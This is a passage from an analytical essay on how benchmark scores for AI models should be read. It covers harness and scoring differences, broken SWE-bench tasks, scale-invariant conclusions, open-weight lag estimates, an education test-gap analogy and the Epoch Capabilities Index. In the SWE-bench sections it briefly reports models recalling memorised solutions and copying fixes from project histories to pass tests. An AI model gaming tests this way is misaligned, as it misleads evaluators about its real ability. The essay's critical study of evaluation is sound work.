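| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |

Opus 4.7 is 5.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on full completion and 0.6 points behind on partial credit, so the choice of scoring method can change which model ranks higher as well as the size of the gap. In a separate analysis of one run per model, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%, which suggests that GPT-5.5 made some progress on more tasks but finished fewer of them. With 108 tasks, the margin of error on the difference in full completion is about 10 points if we treat the results as independent, so the reversal could be due to chance.

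OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Most of the 52-point gap between this and the 20.6% for Opus 4.8 comes from a difference in scoring. Astra's score includes partial credit, while the 20.6% counts only fully completed tasks. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. The tasks also differ, because Astra's score covers only the tasks in an August version of the benchmark that work without internet access, while the 20.6% covers all the tasks in a June version. OpenAI's own table has fairer comparisons, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on the same offline tasks with partial credit.

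### The test harness

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines which tools the model can use and what information is kept from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra that came out on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

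The harness also changed how Astra's reasoning settings ranked. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% with no reasoning and 98.0% with low effort. The gap between no reasoning and maximum reasoning shrank from 27.5 points to 1.9, partly because the adapter scores are close to 100%.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

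ARC Prize plans to publish both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness score compares models under equal conditions, and the adapter score shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A regulator worried about misuse would want the adapter score, since an attacker could use those features too. But measuring the advance over an older model would require giving the older model comparable help.

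Smaller differences of this kind are common. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that a change of harness can move a score by more than 5 points, and that repeating a test with identical prompts can move it by 1 to 3. Averaging more runs reduces the error from repetition, but it will not correct the effects of a different harness, which can stretch gaps and reorder models. Changes in setup can also distort trends over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its setup for that coding benchmark in February 2026, so part of any rise across that date may come from the new setup.

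### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of hidden tests. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details that were missing from the instructions, such as a particular function name.

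If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the real ceiling would be about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so most of the remaining 19 points would have been out of reach. Faults concentrated among the hardest problems lower the ceiling and flatten the top of the scale, so the same capability gain adds fewer points there, whereas faults spread evenly across all difficulties would shrink every gap by the same proportion and leave the scale straight.

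A model that remembers more of the solutions can also outscore one that is better at programming. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and one transcript showed the model recalling details from a later software release. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

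OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Its automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

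Some faults in SWE-bench Pro lower scores, but others raise them, such as tests that check so little that incomplete work passes. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model at 80.3% must have passed at least 75 of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes and leaked solutions others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Because the faults push scores in both directions, the 57-point rise shows that models got better at passing the tests, but not how much of the rise came from better programming.

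### Where the last points matter most, and where the first do

Even on a benchmark with none of these defects, the value of a point depends on how people use the model. Suppose a company wants to file 1,000 expense claims without staff checking each one. A nine-point gain from 50% to 59% success cuts the failures from 500 to 410, so staff still have to check every claim. The same gain from 90% to 99% cuts them from 100 to 10, which may be few enough to stop checking. A claim that is only partly right may be worth nothing. In the expense task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent has to do. An agent that misses the email may submit a wrong claim even if it does everything else correctly.

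The first few points of reliability matter most to someone who can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, each with probability q of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^50. Raising q from 0 to 5% raises that chance from 0 to 92%, and raising q from 5% to 10% raises it only to 99.5%.

Real attempts are not independent, which weakens this argument. OpenAI tested Sol on SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It solved 68.7%, probably because some tasks were beyond the model however often it tried. For an attacker with one particular target, a rise from 0% to 5% on a hacking benchmark matters a great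 deal if the newly solvable tasks resemble that target, and perhaps not at all otherwise.

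## Which conclusions hold whatever the shape of the scale?

An evaluator who cannot rule out these distortions can still draw some conclusions from benchmark scores. A conclusion is safe if it still holds after every score s is replaced with f(s), whichever strictly increasing function f is used. The true mapping from scores to capability is unknown, but it is one of these functions, so the conclusion holds under it too.

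The test assumes that a higher score goes with greater capability. Memorised answers, faulty tasks and unequal harnesses can make that assumption false, and the test does not guard against them.

If applying even one increasing function to the scores overturns a conclusion, that conclusion depends on the shape of the scale. The square, square root and logit (log-odds) are convenient functions to try. A conclusion that holds under all three may still fail under another, so proving that it holds whatever the shape of the scale takes an argument that covers every increasing function.

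### Orders, cut scores and medians

Order passes by definition, since f is increasing. Ranks and the crossing of a cut score depend only on order, so they pass too.

The median of an odd number of scores also comes from the same run whatever the shape of the scale. Suppose a model scores 0.42, 0.45, 0.51, 0.58 and 0.60 in five runs of the same benchmark. Squaring the scores keeps them in the same order, so the median is still the third score, now 0.51 squared. The same holds for the best, second-best and worst runs, because each is one of the actual scores. With an even number of runs, the usual median is the average of the middle two scores, and comparisons between averages can change with the shape of the scale.

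A median taken across different benchmarks is less secure, because each benchmark's scale has its own unknown shape. Suppose model A scores 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 on three benchmarks and model B scores 0.45, 0.40 and 0.70. A has the higher median, 0.50 against 0.45. If we stretch only the first benchmark's scale, so that 0.30 stays the same and 0.45 becomes 0.55, B's median rises to 0.55 and B is ahead. Stretching the scales doesn't change the number of benchmarks each model wins (one for A and two for B), but that number does depend on which benchmarks the evaluator picked.

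### Gaps, averages and trends

Suppose one model improves from 0.30 to 0.50 and another from 0.70 to 0.85. Which improved more depends on the scale.

| Scale | Gain from 0.30 to 0.50 | Gain from 0.70 to 0.85 | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.20 | 0.15 | First |
| Square root | 0.16 | 0.09 | First |
| Square | 0.16 | 0.23 | Second |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.89 | Second |

We can tell which of two score gaps is larger, whatever the shape of the scale, only when one gap contains the other. A rise from 0.30 to 0.70 is larger than a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 on every scale, because it also includes the rise from 0.30 to 0.50. When two gaps lie in separate parts of the scale, either could be larger, because some increasing function of the scores is steep across the first and almost flat across the second, and another does the opposite.

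A ranking by average score can change with the shape of the scale, because an average lets a gain on one benchmark make up for a loss on another. A model that scores 0.5 on each of two benchmarks averages 0.5, and a model that scores 0.1 and 0.85 averages 0.475. If the scores are squared, the averages become 0.25 and 0.37, and the second model is ahead. The ranking holds whatever the shape of the scale if one model is ahead on every benchmark, which is the same condition that applied to the cutoff proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues.

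Whether progress is accelerating depends on the shape of the scale as well as on the models, because we judge acceleration by comparing one gap with the next. For example, a steady rise through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 speeds up if we square the scores and slows down if we take their square roots. Any rising series becomes a straight line on a suitable scale. If f turns each score into the date on which the series reached it, the transformed series rises by one unit per unit of time.

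Two developers' speeds can be compared on any scale if both covered the same range of scores. If one took twelve months to go from 0.3 to 0.5 and the other took six, the second was faster over that range, because both made the same improvement, however large it was.

### When a point is worth roughly the same everywhere

If the test is applied strictly, comparing a 70-point gain with a 1-point gain is no easier than comparing a 20-point gain with a 15-point gain. Most people would say this discards too much information. An evaluator who doesn't know the shape of the scale may still have reason to think it isn't wildly uneven, and that is enough for some comparisons.

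Suppose each point on the benchmark is worth at least m units of capability and at most M. A gap of d₁ points is then worth at least m × d₁, and a gap of d₂ points is worth at most M × d₂. The first gap is certainly the larger if

m × d₁ > M × d₂, which is the same as d₁/d₂ > M/m.

When the two gaps lie in separate parts of the scale and their ratio is below M/m, either gap could have the greater total value. The second would if the mapping gave the lowest value, m, to every point in the first gap and the highest, M, to every point in the second.

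In the table above, the two gains are 20 and 15 points, a ratio of 1.33. The raw comparison is guaranteed to hold only if the most valuable point is worth less than a third more than the least valuable one. The log-odds scale reverses the comparison, even though its steepest point between 0.30 and 0.85 is only about twice as steep as its flattest. A comparison of 60 points with 10 would hold under any mapping with M/m below 6.

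If two gaps overlap, the shared part adds the same amount to both, so we can ignore it when comparing them. Rises from 0.30 to 0.60 and from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, share the stretch from 0.50 to 0.60. Removing it leaves 20 points of the first rise and 10 of the second, so the first rise is larger whenever M/m is below 2.

The bound also applies to rates. If a benchmark score rises twice as fast after some date as before it, we can be certain that capability sped up only if M/m is below 2. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in 2026 when it used a slope ratio, which divides an index's rate of rise after a chosen date by its rate before.

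The evaluator needs only the ratio M/m, so the unit of capability doesn't matter, as long as it measures a quantity whose differences are meaningful, such as hours of expert work saved. The ratio is hard to get. It can't be calculated from the benchmark scores alone, and it may be large. On the invented benchmark with 60 tasks at one level of difficulty and four at the next, one step in ability added 60 points in one place and 4 in another, so M/m is at least 15. At a ceiling, M has no finite value, because a model can improve without limit after it has solved every task.

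### How far behind, in months

How far one developer is behind another can be measured by how much later it reached the same score. Unlike a gap in points, this delay doesn't depend on the shape of the scale. Suppose a closed model first reached 50% in January and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, first reached 50% in June. The open model was five months behind at that score. Squaring the scores would change both from 50% to 25%, but the delay would still be five months.

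More generally, a model's lag is its release date minus the first date on which any model from the leading group scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page, applies this definition to a composite index from Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was nine index points higher, and the lag doesn't measure how much capability those points represent.

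Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number per model that it fits jointly from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

To decide what counts as "significantly better", Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. It treated an open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those samples. This rule favors the open model, so noisier scores would make the lag look shorter. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The choice of rule matters when scores are close. In Epoch's table, Kimi K2.6,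 an open model from April 2026, has an estimate of 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, has 153.5, with an uncertainty of several points on each.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in offensive cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

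DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but on the long attack in the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model was seven months older than V4-Pro and not the strongest closed model of its time, so V4-Pro's lag there must be more than seven months. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

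The published estimates differ with the kind of task and the period.

| Estimate | What the models did | Average lag or range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
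| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

The last two come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject. The lags differ because models rank differently on different tasks, and rescaling a single benchmark cannot reconcile them. Some may also be too short, since Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. AISI's estimate may be too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

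Epoch AI also reports gaps in index points, which are harder to compare over time. It put the average gap at about 7 points in October 2025 and at 8 points in May 2026. In October, it described the gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. But in the table it published with the May estimate, those two models are only 2.7 points apart, presumably because Epoch had refitted the index as it added results. The change from 7 to 8 points doesn't show that the gap widened, because the two estimates use different versions of the scale. The lags of three and four months are easier to compare because both are in months, although a refit can also change a lag if it changes which models are ahead.

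A lag in months suits decisions that depend on timing. AISI treats its lag as preparation time, the period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Planning around that period still requires a forecast that the next open models will follow after a similar delay. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether they will match the large jumps of April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

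The lag can shrink while the gap in capability grows. If the leading models improve sharply after a quiet year, open models may be only four months behind but have a larger capability gap than when they were eight months behind. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's ranking above GLM-5.2 holds on any increasing scale, but the size of its gap to the US models depends on the benchmark.

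### What happened to a gap between schoolchildren

Education researchers have dealt with this problem for much longer and have data on how much it matters. In the United States, Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found that Black children started school only modestly behind white children in reading, but the gap then widened sharply. Family background explained most of the initial gap but not its growth, so the schools seemed to be causing the growth.

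In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (2012; final version in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2013), Bond and Lang asked whether the widening of this gap depended on the scale. They used reading scores from two large surveys of American children, one that used a test called the PIAT and another, the ECLS-K, that had its own assessment. They measured the gap as the difference between the average scores of white and Black children, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade. Then they searched for order-preserving scales that minimized the gap's growth and others that maximized it.

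| Test | Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIAT | Published | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| PIAT | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| PIAT | Most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| PIAT | Best match to an earlier test | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| ECLS-K | Published | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ECLS-K | Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K | Best prediction of third-grade scores | 0.47 | 0.73 |

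Depending on the scale, the same children's answers on the PIAT are consistent with a gap that more than doubles or one that almost disappears. On the ECLS-K, the gap grows by anything from 0.05 to 0.64 standard deviations. The conclusion that white children were ahead in third grade held up better. They led on every ECLS-K scale in the table, by between 0.51 and 0.75 standard deviations, a range narrow enough for some purposes.

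One could fairly object that nobody would choose the extreme scales. Bond and Lang concede that these are close to step functions, with long flat stretches and a few large jumps, so M/m is enormous. They therefore also looked for more defensible scales, those that best linked a child's early score to a later one. For the PIAT, they used a vocabulary test that the children had taken before age four. The resulting scale differs only modestly from the published one, but on it the gap shrinks slightly between kindergarten and third grade instead of more than doubling. About 18% of third-graders scored higher than any kindergartner, so the scale is least reliable for them. That problem is smaller in second grade, and the gap is also almost flat up to that point, whereas on the published scale it had already reached 0.58 by then.

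For the ECLS-K, the best-predicting scale still shows growth, though less of it, and all of it comes after first grade. Another calculation supports this. Bond and Lang kept every child's rank fixed and changed only the spacing between ranks from the kindergarten scale to the third-grade scale. The change in spacing accounted for 0.09 of the gap's total growth of 0.35, or 0.13 if they used the third-grade ranks. The rest came from children changing rank.

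Ranks stay the same whatever the shape of the scale, but the conclusions people draw from them may not hold. Bond and Lang imagine a test of three skills that children learn in order, with possible scores of a, b, c and d. Two Black children score a and c, and two white children score b and c. A year later each child has moved up one level, so the Black children score b and d and the white children score c and d. The gap in percentiles has not changed. But if b and c are almost the same level of skill, the gap in skill has fallen from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If instead a is close to b and c is close to d, it has grown from zero to 1.15.

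One group can safely be called ahead of another, whatever the scale, only if it has the larger share of members above every possible score. Bond and Lang credit the statistician Bruce Spencer with pointing this out in 1983. If the larger share switches from one group to the other at some score, either group can be ahead on average, depending on the scale.

Checking only one score can lead to a different mistake. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, American states reported the percentage of pupils who were "proficient", meaning above a cut score. Ho (2008), in *The Problem with "Proficiency"*, argued that these percentages give a limited and unrepresentative picture of trends and gaps. Stretching the scale moves no pupil across the cut score, so each percentage passes the invariance test. But the size of the gap between two percentages depends on where the cut score is.

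Suppose two groups of pupils have bell-shaped scores with the same spread and averages half a standard deviation apart. Both groups then improve by one standard deviation, so the distance between their averages stays the same. With a high cut score, the share of proficient pupils might rise from 23% to 60% in the stronger group and from 11% to 40% in the weaker one, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. With a cut score one standard deviation lower, the shares would rise from 60% to 89% and from 40% to 77%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 12. One official could use correct figures to report that the weaker group was falling behind, and another could use correct figures to report that it was catching up.

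The same thing can happen when evaluators measure uplift by comparing how many people finish a task with and without access to an AI model. If the task is very easy or very hard, the two percentages will be close even if the model helps a good deal. The difference is real for that task but a poor guide to how much the model would help with a harder or easier one.

Bond and Lang later tried to base the scale on an outcome outside the test. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2013), they replaced each score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score went on to complete. On this scale, the gap again grew quickly in the early years, but after they corrected for measurement error, it was large and roughly constant.

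### The quarrel over forbidden averages

Stevens concluded from his scale types that some statistics, including the ordinary average, are inappropriate for an ordinal scale. Psychologists and statisticians have argued about this ever since. The best-known objection is a comic story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor sells numbers for football shirts from a machine. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low and that the older students are laughing. A statistician averages the numbers and shows that a fair machine would hardly ever produce an average that low. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels, so nobody may add them up. The statistician replies that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

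Velleman and Wilkinson took the same side forty years later. They objected that real data seldom fit neatly into one of Stevens's types. They thought an analyst should be free to calculate whatever helps, and might discover only during the analysis what kind of scale the data support.

They are right that averages can be calculated on any type of scale. But Lord's statistician was asking only whether the machine had handed out too many low numbers. He did not conclude that the first-year team was worse at football by the difference between the averages, and his calculation could not have supported that conclusion. Similarly, if a new model averages 62% over five tests and the old one averages 58%, anyone can calculate the difference and check whether chance could explain it. The result is a sound claim about shares of tasks solved. The invariance test applies to the further claim that the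 new model is more capable by some amount, or that it improved more than its predecessor did.

How much the shape of the scale matters in practice depends on the claim. The psychologist Robert Thorndike, whom Bond and Lang quote, wrote in 1966 that treating score steps as equal usually does little harm in rough studies of how two things are related, but is much more serious when studying something as fragile as a change in a score. The PIAT results support this. The scales that best linked the PIAT to the earlier vocabulary test raised the correlation between the two only from 0.32 to 0.35, so either the old or the new scales would have been adequate for studying that relationship. But the same small adjustment changed the estimated growth in the gap between Black and white children by third grade from an increase of 0.36 standard deviations to a decrease of 0.05.

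## Can a fitted index or a unit of time supply the missing scale?

The PIAT results show that a small change of scale can reverse a conclusion about growth. Comparing capability gaps between AI models therefore requires a scale with equal steps. Researchers have proposed either an index that a statistical model infers from many benchmarks or a unit people already understand, such as an hour of human work.

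### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main example of the first kind, and Anthropic keeps an internal version of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

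score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. Exam researchers call C a latent ability and σ the link function that connects it to the score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets the model solve many more of them.

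The formula lets us compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model P scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second, so the second is about 2 units harder. Model Q has taken only the second and scores 50%. Q is therefore about 2 units more capable than P, and the formula predicts it would score 88% on the first.

Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the models' capabilities. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages large values. There are about five scores for each of the 253 numbers it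 estimates.

The data do not fix the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both the zero point and the unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI has rescaled the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Stevens allowed such changes for an interval scale because they don't change the relative sizes of gaps.

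Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. In theory, a 10-point jump should be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope should mean that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index came out, for example, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. If that relation held everywhere and a model at 140 had a horizon of one hour, the step from 140 to 150 would add three hours, while the step from 100 to 110 would add about 42 seconds.

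### The assumed curve sets the distances

Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic curve places the first about 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, the second level with it and the third about 2 units above. The second gap is about twice the first in these units, but only 1.7 times the first in percentage points. Other curves would produce different ratios.

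| Assumed curve | Size of the second gap relative to the first |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 1.7 |
| S-curve that approaches 100% quickly, 1 − exp(−e^x) | 1.4 |
| S-curve that approaches 100% slowly, exp(−e^(−x)) | 2.7 |

To check their method, Ho and colleagues compared the straight line with the logistic curve using cross-validation, repeatedly hiding some scores and predicting them from the rest. The logistic curve had an R² (the share of variation in scores that a model accounts for) of 0.864, and the straight line had 0.868. They concluded that the two perform similarly well, so the scores give little reason to prefer either. Yet on a single benchmark the logistic curve, unlike the straight line, stretches the gaps near 0% and 100%, as the logit does.

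A joint fit reduces this difference, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark is usually in the middle range of a harder one, where the two curves are more alike. For this reason Lewis, whose essay on general capability makes the most detailed case against the index, considers the choice of curve a relatively minor problem. He expects another reasonable curve to change details, such as how the step from one version of Gemini to the next compares with the step from o3 to o3-pro, but not the overall pattern. When he replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which discards all information about distances, the ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values.

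This is reassuring about the overall picture, but not about comparisons of gaps. A change of scale that looks just as modest could reverse those comparisons, as one did with the PIAT.

### One shape for every benchmark

Lewis's more serious objection is to the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Suppose we replace the scale C with K = e^C. Models at 1, 2 and 3 on C are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on K, so two equal steps become steps of 4.7 and 12.7. If we write ln K in place of C in the formula, every predicted score stays the same, but the curves are no longer logistic in K and their shapes vary with the benchmark's slope. Since both scales fit the scores equally well, no amount of score data could show that C is right and K is wrong. We can prefer C only by assuming that the curves are logistic on the true scale of capability.

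Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. He also finds that some benchmarks on Epoch's website look more S-shaped than others, but the data are too noisy and sparse to determine the curve. Ho and colleagues note two cases that their formula doesn't account for. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, so the curve starts there instead of at 0%, and on a benchmark with faulty tasks, the curve may level off below 100%.

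The problem is worst for the newest benchmarks, where the data are thinnest. Most models score near zero on them, on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. The distance on the index that corresponds to one percentage point also varies with the score. With a slope of 1, it is about 0.04 units near 50% and 0.21 units near 95%, so small errors in scores near the ceiling become large errors on the index.

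### Benchmarks built around the models

Designers usually build benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, as Vaintrob pointed out, and this can affect a fitted index too. Lewis illustrates the danger with a deliberately bad scale, a model's rank among all models released so far. The top rank rises by 1 if a company releases one greatly improved model, but by 100 if it releases the same improvement as a hundred small upgrades, so the scale partly measures how the company schedules its releases.

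A benchmark index could have a similar fault. If capability were levelling off but each new benchmark separated models within a narrower range of ability than the last, models would still climb through the benchmarks at the usual pace. The slopes are meant to correct for this, because a given rise in log-odds counts for half as many units on a benchmark with a slope of 2 as on one with a slope of 1. Lewis accepts that this correction can work, provided the benchmarks share one shape.

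A fitted index also has to use the right slopes. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep if he removes the penalty on large values. If a benchmark's true slope is 2 but the fit puts it at 1.5, a rise from 30% to 70% counts as 1.13 units instead of 0.85. Such an error, concentrated in recent benchmarks, would make recent progress look a third faster than it was.

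The benchmarks' subject matter has also shifted. In 2024, when the ECI began to rise faster, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Benchmark designers were also producing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis suggests that the index may have come to give more weight to what the new models did best, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive. He also concedes that reasoning may matter more at higher levels of capability, in which case the added weight would be appropriate.

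Ho and colleagues confirm that the single number does not capture some of the models' specialisation. Their formula predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests models with images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. Adding coding benchmarks would therefore raise Claude models on the index. They acknowledge that even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

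To test how much the index depends on particular benchmarks, they repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time. Across these runs, the leading models' yearly gain had a median of 0.54 units, close to the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no small group of benchmarks drives the trend. It does little to address Lewis's worry, because every random selection would contain the same drift towards steeper slopes and more reasoning.

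In the comments on Lewis's essay, a reader proposed testing the 2024 speed-up by refitting the index with other curves, using only benchmarks older than the model they score, and letting a benchmark's slope depend on whether it came before or after the model. Lewis thought these tests worth trying but expected the speed-up to survive a change of curve and to weaken only mildly with older benchmarks. He would not treat its survival as proof, since the data could still share a distortion that none of the tests removes. If the speed-up vanished under another reasonable curve, he would count that as much stronger evidence against it. He added that simulations could show whether small differences between the benchmarks' curves can create large changes of speed, or whether that would take distortions not seen in the data.

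A critic who would not accept a favourable result should say what would count in the index's favour. One answer is simple behaviour, which was Tukey's reason for transforming the readings of a faulty balance. Ho and colleagues put no dates or training compute into the fit, yet the leading models' capabilities rise in a roughly straight line over time, and capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units on average. The families range from 0.28 to 0.46, with only four models in each, so the pattern is still loose. It makes the ECI convenient for forecasting, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability, because any rising series is straight on some scale.

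### What Rasch and Mokken models give up

The ECI is based on item response theory, a branch of exam research. Researchers normally apply the theory to answers to single questions, but Ho and colleagues use a benchmark's average score because results for single questions are often unavailable. The theory also allows stronger or weaker assumptions than Epoch's.

The Rasch model makes the stronger assumption that every question has the same slope, so the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(D − C)), where C is ability and D is the question's difficulty. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, on every question, however hard. If slopes vary, the same unit might multiply the odds by 2.7 on one question and by 7.4 on another. A Rasch unit has a definite meaning, and the distance between two AI models doesn't depend on which questions they answered.

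This requires questions that all separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, and AI benchmarks differ a good deal in this respect. Lewis also calls the Rasch model "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because its scale measures the odds of answering questions correctly, which need not rise in proportion to the skill behind the answers.

A Rasch scale gets its distances from inconsistency, meaning how often a model fails questions below its level and solves questions above it. If every model solved all the questions up to its own level and none beyond, the results would put the models in order but would not show the size of the gaps between them.

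Mokken scaling, by contrast, assumes only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. It can include benchmarks with curves of any such shape, but the abilities it produces are fixed only up to a monotone transformation, so they rank models without measuring the distances between them. The ECI lies between Rasch and Mokken scaling. It drops Rasch's assumption of equal slopes, so its unit loses its simple meaning, but it still assumes that all benchmarks share one form of curve, and its distances depend on that assumption.

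The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychometricians assume traits such as intelligence are quantities, and build this assumption into their models instead of testing it. A good fit doesn't answer his objection, because scales C and K fit equally well but differ on every gap. Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so scales based on them differed, and physicists improved their instruments and theory together until they had a measure of temperature that did not depend on the liquid. Lewis cites this history as a reason for hope, but notes that AI researchers have few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water.

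### Ability scales and construct validity

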